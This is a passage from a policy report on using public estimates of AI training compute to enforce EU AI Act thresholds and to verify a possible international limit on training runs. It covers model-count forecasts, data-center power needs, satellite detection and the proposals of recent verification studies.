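Researchers could check these classifications against an official list of models with systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish such a list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had given low priority to a related task, setting the criteria for designating such models.

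Even an official list would be difficult to compare with Epoch's estimates. Epoch's 33 models date from before August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that old into compliance. The Commission can also exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it, so a mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean Epoch's estimate was wrong.

### How many models will the rules cover?

A regulator deciding how many staff to hire needs only a rough count of models, and public estimates are much better suited to that. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the world's total AI compute, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017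 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of 10 of the largest used about 90 percent of training compute.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its projections on spending on the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. Its central scenario extends past trends, and two others assume much slower or much faster investment growth.

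| Forecast | Threshold | By | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much companies will invest or how many of them will train models near the largest size. Errors in the estimates for individual models contribute much less. Kumar and Manning's growth rate is a subjective average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold.

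Epoch forecast that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. That date is close, but outsiders can't check the forecast because public estimates put only a handful of models above that level. Either the forecast was too high or most of the models it predicted have no public estimate. McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP is some evidence that the forecast was too high.

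The forecasts also don't count exactly the models that the laws cover. Epoch counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, which is close to the Commission's approach when one company makes them all. But a company that heavily modifies someone else's model can add to the number of models the law covers, and a model offered only outside the EU doesn't fall under the AI Act.

A fixed threshold will cover more models every year as compute grows. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far and covers every model within a factor of 10 of it. In their median forecast, that would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Applying this rule requires knowing the size of the largest run. The threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if that run is still Grok 4's, but about six times higher if the largest run has kept up with the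 growth trend. A regulator that receives developers' filings could set this threshold, but outsiders wouldn't know what it was.

### Choosing whom to question

A regulator can use a weak estimate to decide which companies to ask about their models, because asking does little harm if the model turns out to be below the threshold. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission didn't publish the full list.

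Errors in individual estimates also matter less because the regulator is choosing companies, not models. Epoch's 33 models come from 12 developers, and eight of them are OpenAI's. Even if several of those eight estimates are too high, OpenAI would very likely still have a model above the threshold.

The greater danger is missing a company that nobody suspects. Epoch looked for candidates among developers with enough chips, high scores on leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models. That search would probably find most companies that release a strong model, but it can't find one that keeps its model private.

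Private models may fall outside the EU's rules anyway. The AI Act excludes models used for research and development before a company places them on the market, which Huxiu criticizes as a loophole. But the Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells, which narrows the exclusion.

### Checking a filing and proving a breach

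Public estimates are much less useful once a company has stated a figure. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, while an outsider's confident estimate is 2 × 10²⁵, accurate to within a factor of 3. The outsider's interval, 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, includes the developer's figure, so the two don't conflict. The outsider could challenge the filing only with an estimate above 2.7 × 10²⁵, or above 9 × 10²⁵ if the estimate were accurate only to within a factor of 10.

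Hardware data won't help much with a threshold as low as 10²⁵ FLOP, because every leading developer has hundreds of times as many chips as a run of that size needs. The Commission can do better by asking developers for the inputs to both counting methods and comparing the results, as outsiders can for DeepSeek-V3. A developer would then have to falsify several records consistently to hide a large run.

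To prove that a developer broke the duty to notify, the Commission would have to show that the model passed the threshold and that the two-week deadline had expired. Even a confident outside estimate of three times the threshold leaves a 5 percent chance that the model was below it. It also can't show when the developer knew. The evidence would have to come from training logs, cloud bills or employees, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

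The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without proving that it passed 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the amount of compute. Compute can be counted directly or inferred from other evidence, such as the estimated cost, length or energy use of training. Outsiders use the same kinds of evidence, so their work could support a designation even if it couldn't support a fine for failing to notify.

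### Is compute the right thing to measure?

The main objection to these laws is that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with less compute. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold covers more capable models each year and also misses more of them. Claude models were among the strongest on the market in 2026, so if McCandlish is right, some very capable models probably fell below the American threshold. The Commission's counting rules add another gap, because a small model can learn from the output of a much larger one without the larger one's training compute being counted toward its total.

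High compute doesn't guarantee broad ability either. The Commission wouldn't treat a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as general-purpose if it could only transcribe speech, and it calls compute "an imperfect proxy". Under recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk, and benchmarks should supplement them.

Supporters reply that a compute threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Compute also reflects both the model's size and the amount of data. Among eight small models the Commission examined, one with 600 million parameters took more compute than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on 11 times as much text. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using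 compute as one of several triggers for direct tests.

EU law also allows for mistakes in both directions. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its compute, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The supporters' reply is therefore fairly strong for the EU, provided the Commission uses this power, but weaker where a law relies on the threshold alone.

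Outsiders can often check the capability of models on the market more easily than their compute. Seven of the compute estimates on Epoch's list are based only on test scores. A regulator that used those estimates as a proxy for capability would be inferring capability from compute that was itself inferred from test scores, adding error at each step. Using the scores directly would avoid this, but the regulator would still have to standardize the test conditions, especially for reasoning models.

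## Could public methods monitor an international limit on AI training?

The European Commission can demand records from AI developers and fine them. Countries that agreed to limit AI training would have no such authority over one another, and each would worry that the others were cheating.

To monitor a limit, independent researchers would first need a baseline list of the chips and data centers each country has. They would then have to notice if someone used a listed site for a forbidden run or built one that wasn't on the list. They would have to notice quickly, because once a 100-day training run ends, the model's owner can copy and hide it. Outsiders took months to announce each of China's new missile silo fields. The silos were still there when they were found, but a similar delay would be too long to stop a training run.

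### How arms control divides the work

Under nuclear treaties, governments declare what they have, as the United States and Russia did twice a year under New START. Inspectors visit the declared sites to check. Intelligence agencies look for anything a government has left out, using satellites and other methods that don't need the other side's permission ("national technical means"). Outside researchers have no formal role, but they publish estimates that anyone can examine, and they sometimes find things that governments haven't announced.

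This arrangement has a good record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures in the systems that checked compliance with START, New START and the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. Those systems detected all known attempts at serious violations, but there were at most a few, and the record can't include cheating that nobody noticed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated its safeguards on declared nuclear sites, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly missed weapons programs at undeclared ones. Other countries discovered those programs, or the governments running them abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. An AI agreement that checked only declared data centers would have the same weakness.

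*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the AI problem in a similar way. The parties have to confirm that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and that no undeclared computing took place in either known or hidden data centers. Public methods can help find hidden sites, but they show very little about what the chips in a known site are doing.

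### How much power would a forbidden run need?

The chance of noticing a hidden run depends largely on the size of the site it needs. An H100 at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

FLOP per chip = 3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹

chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000

IT power = 29,000 × 1,450 W ≈ 42 MW

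Epoch AI says its researchers are likely to miss data centers below 100 megawatts. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on the same chips would need about 424 megawatts, and a site that large is hard to overlook.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts to 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. If Google keeps its current chips running, the new ones will need about 220 watts per H100-equivalent. The table uses that figure for the last two rows and assumes 35 percent utilization for 8-bit arithmetic.

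| Chips | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 42 MW | 424 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit | 24 MW | 245 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit | 14 MW | 140 MW |
| Google's projected 2028 additions, 16-bit | 7 MW | 66 MW |
| Google's projected 2028 additions, 8-bit | 4 MW | 37 MW |

On these assumptions, even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would fit in a site below 100 megawatts within two years. Past trends also reduce the power needed for a given run, though more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, which halves the power needed about every 2.4 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a factor of about 1.6 a year for the chips alone, which would halve it every 1.5 years.

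A violator could also use fewer chips by training for longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a full year takes only about 8,000 H100s and 12 megawatts. Companies avoid such long runs today because a competitor could start later and overtake them, but that risk would matter less if an agreement held competitors back.

### Where could the parties set a limit?

Monitors can enforce a limit only if it is higher than the largest training run that fits in a site they might miss. If they could miss any site below 100 megawatts, a violator could use such a site for 100 days to perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with H100s, 7 × 10²⁶ with GB200s in 8-bit arithmetic, or up to 2.7 × 10²⁷ with the chips Epoch projects for Omaha.

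A limit monitored only by public methods would therefore have to be close to 10²⁷ FLOP today and rise every year. The largest publicly known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so such a limit wouldn't have prohibited any run that outsiders know about. If monitors could find every site above 10 megawatts, the limit could be ten times lower.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four specify an amount of compute above which they would prohibit training:

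| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring above | H100s for the largest permitted run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | 2,900 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 290 |

The last proposal would also monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Satellites can't find equipment that small, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs less than half a megawatt. The two limits of 10²⁷ FLOP are near the level that public methods could monitor now, but the same proposals require licenses for much smaller runs.

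Proposals set low limits partly because better training methods let a smaller run produce an equally dangerous model. The parties would therefore want to lower the limit over time, but better chips would make even the original limit harder to monitor.

Nuclear negotiators also had to agree on how to verify a limit. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the American and Soviet positions on a complete test ban in early 1963 differed mainly in the number of inspections allowed each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that August did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes at a distance. An AI agreement could likewise cover only training runs too large to hide, but it would then permit smaller ones that might matter just as much.

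### What do the verification proposals require?

Most proposed verification systems rely on records and access, and use remote observation to catch what those miss. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory onward. A developer would also have to provide evidence of how it trained a model, and inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check that evidence.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts ten methods by the cooperation they need. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, others need its consent, and the rest need special rules for AI hardware. An Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that countries could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version of this verification would require monitoring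 hardware in the data centers and a separate facility that both sides trust, where computers could check the records without revealing companies' secrets.

The next table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, shows what four of the proposals would use. A challenge inspection is a visit that one party can demand when it suspects a violation.

| Proposal | Chip records | On-site checks | Remote observation |
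|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | Registry of locations, factory inspections, financial intelligence | Inspectors, challenge inspections | Satellites, aircraft, electricity use |
| Oxford study, 2025 | Production tracking, registry, factory inspections | The same, plus cameras and monitoring devices | Satellites, aircraft, electricity use |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2025 | All of the above, plus reports of how owners use their chips | The same, plus reruns of declared training | Satellites, electricity use, signals intelligence, geophysical sensors |
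| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Production tracking, registry, usage reports | The same, including reruns | Satellites, aircraft, signals intelligence |

Public evidence plays a small part in these plans. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that record network traffic or measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Satellite images and open sources appear only as "less robust" supplements.

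The stronger layers don't exist yet in a form that governments could trust. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip features and outside devices until engineers improve them substantially. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Outsiders could be more useful if governments verified declared training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes matching every publicly available model to a verified run. A model with no matching run would be evidence of undeclared training. The paper argues that if every model had a match, a significant unverified run would be unlikely. That conclusion seems too strong, because a government or company could keep the resulting model to itself. Anthropic's three internal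 models from 2026 show that developers already withhold models for ordinary reasons.

### What newer proposals would measure

Several proposals from late 2026 concern what companies do with known chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety work and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly any agreement short of switching the chips off would need such audited reports, because a violator could otherwise do prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

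In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job. They don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. In their example, the share of compute used to make AI more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent. A 6 percent error couldn't hide a company's failure to make a cut that large.

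That error could still hide a large training run. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it would be about 104,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Those chips could perform 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic in 100 days. Even so, audited reports would be far more precise than outside estimates, such as Epoch's wide range for the share of Meta's chips that Meta's AI lab uses.

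*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself, including ways to detect covert projects. Such limits could slow the improvements in training methods that make smaller runs more dangerous. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) make the legal case for constraints on AI development that independent auditors can check.

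If countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. The author isn't an expert, but Baker and colleagues' account of the unfinished technology supports this view. A complete shutdown would also be the easiest limit for outsiders to monitor, because images of turning fans or water vapor can show that a site is running, even though they can't show whether it is training a model.

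### What are the chances of finding an undeclared site?

Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt threshold for reliable detection by satellite comes from one small test. Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. The test didn't involve owners who were trying to hide anything.

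Engineering gives some reason to expect a change near that size. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings no larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a group of towers beside a building that small would be unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

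Concealment makes detection much less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, a violator could perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Electricity records wouldn't necessarily expose such a site either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power a large site without the grid.

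*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China each move their chips to licensed data centers that the other can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly by finding the largest data centers and checking manufacturers' customer records.

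A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate. If China began preparing a year before the agreement, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This range is an 80% interval and assumes the United States enforces the agreement competently. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so China could divert 20,000 to 280,000 of them. In 100 days, that hardware could perform between 7 × 10²⁵ and almost 10²⁷ FLOP.

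That range includes runs both below and far above a limit of 10²⁶. The group tolerates the gap mainly because it calculates that a hidden project with so little compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The calculation depends on how much the project could learn from research elsewhere, and the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

These estimates also assume that governments can use company records and intelligence, so researchers limited to public sources would do worse. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the chips that Epoch hasn't linked to a named company, but that about a million H100-equivalents might remain unaccounted for. That many chips could support more than thirty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

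### Could public estimates help an agreement?

Public estimates could give negotiators a common starting point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates how many leading AI chips the largest American companies and Chinese customers own. Both sides could examine the assumptions behind these estimates and compare the results with each other's declarations. The comparison would probably raise questions if a government declared only half of its chips.

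Public methods would miss smaller omissions. The difference between Epoch's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled to China amounts to enough chips for about 45 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

Governments may find public evidence easier to use than their own intelligence because they can show it without revealing a secret source. The images of China's silo fields, for example, helped the public judge what American officials had said about China's nuclear arsenal. Public images would also help countries that don't have spy satellites. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one layer of verification for future AI agreements.

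Watching for new construction could give early warning of the largest violations. Under Epoch's usual assumption, outsiders who spotted a new site when its roof was finished would have about five months to ask what it was for. They would get no warning this way if a company used an existing data center for a forbidden run.

### Could they do harm?

False alarms would be a serious problem because violations would probably be rare. Suppose there are 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts, which is within a published range of 335 to 1,325, and one of them is secretly breaking the agreement. If a method flags 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant sites, it will raise about 50 false alarms. Each alarm would have less than a 2 percent chance of identifying the violator.

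Many other sites could also arouse suspicion. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American bitcoin mines, which have a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts and, like AI data centers, use power around the clock.

Honest mistakes would matter more under an agreement. Epoch's errors about Stargate Abilene and Meta's Prometheus did little harm, but similar errors during a dispute between rival governments could look like evidence of cheating.

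Public evidence would also help China monitor the United States more than it would help the United States monitor China. Epoch AI's database still consists mostly of American sites, because American companies and local governments publish so much. A violator can also learn from published methods what to conceal, such as outdoor cooling equipment.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear experience to warn against worst-case thinking. That warning applies to estimates of computing capacity. Each of the five leading developers has enough chips to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP many times over, so anyone who treated capacity as evidence of use would conclude that all five were violating it. Panda also stresses the importance of definitions. Two governments could agree on that limit and later find that only one had counted the compute used to generate training data.

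Public estimates would be most useful for prompting questions if the agreement provided a way to answer them, such as a challenge inspection. Without one, an estimate could raise suspicions that nobody could resolve.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they haven't announced a limit on training compute. In September 2026 the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

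Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Outsiders could hardly verify that commitment, because it concerns how officers make decisions inside a command system.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be confident that AI serves good purposes and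 stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the guardrails limits training compute. The ones on openness and independent checks could still help researchers if governments required developers to disclose compute figures, but the announcement mentions no such requirement. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. A compute limit would need it even more, because American and Chinese companies train most of the largest models. Panda recommends doing the technical work on verification now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. If the Oxford study is right that the necessary tools would take a few years, governments that waited for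 a political breakthrough before developing them would have to start with shutdowns, inspectors and satellites.
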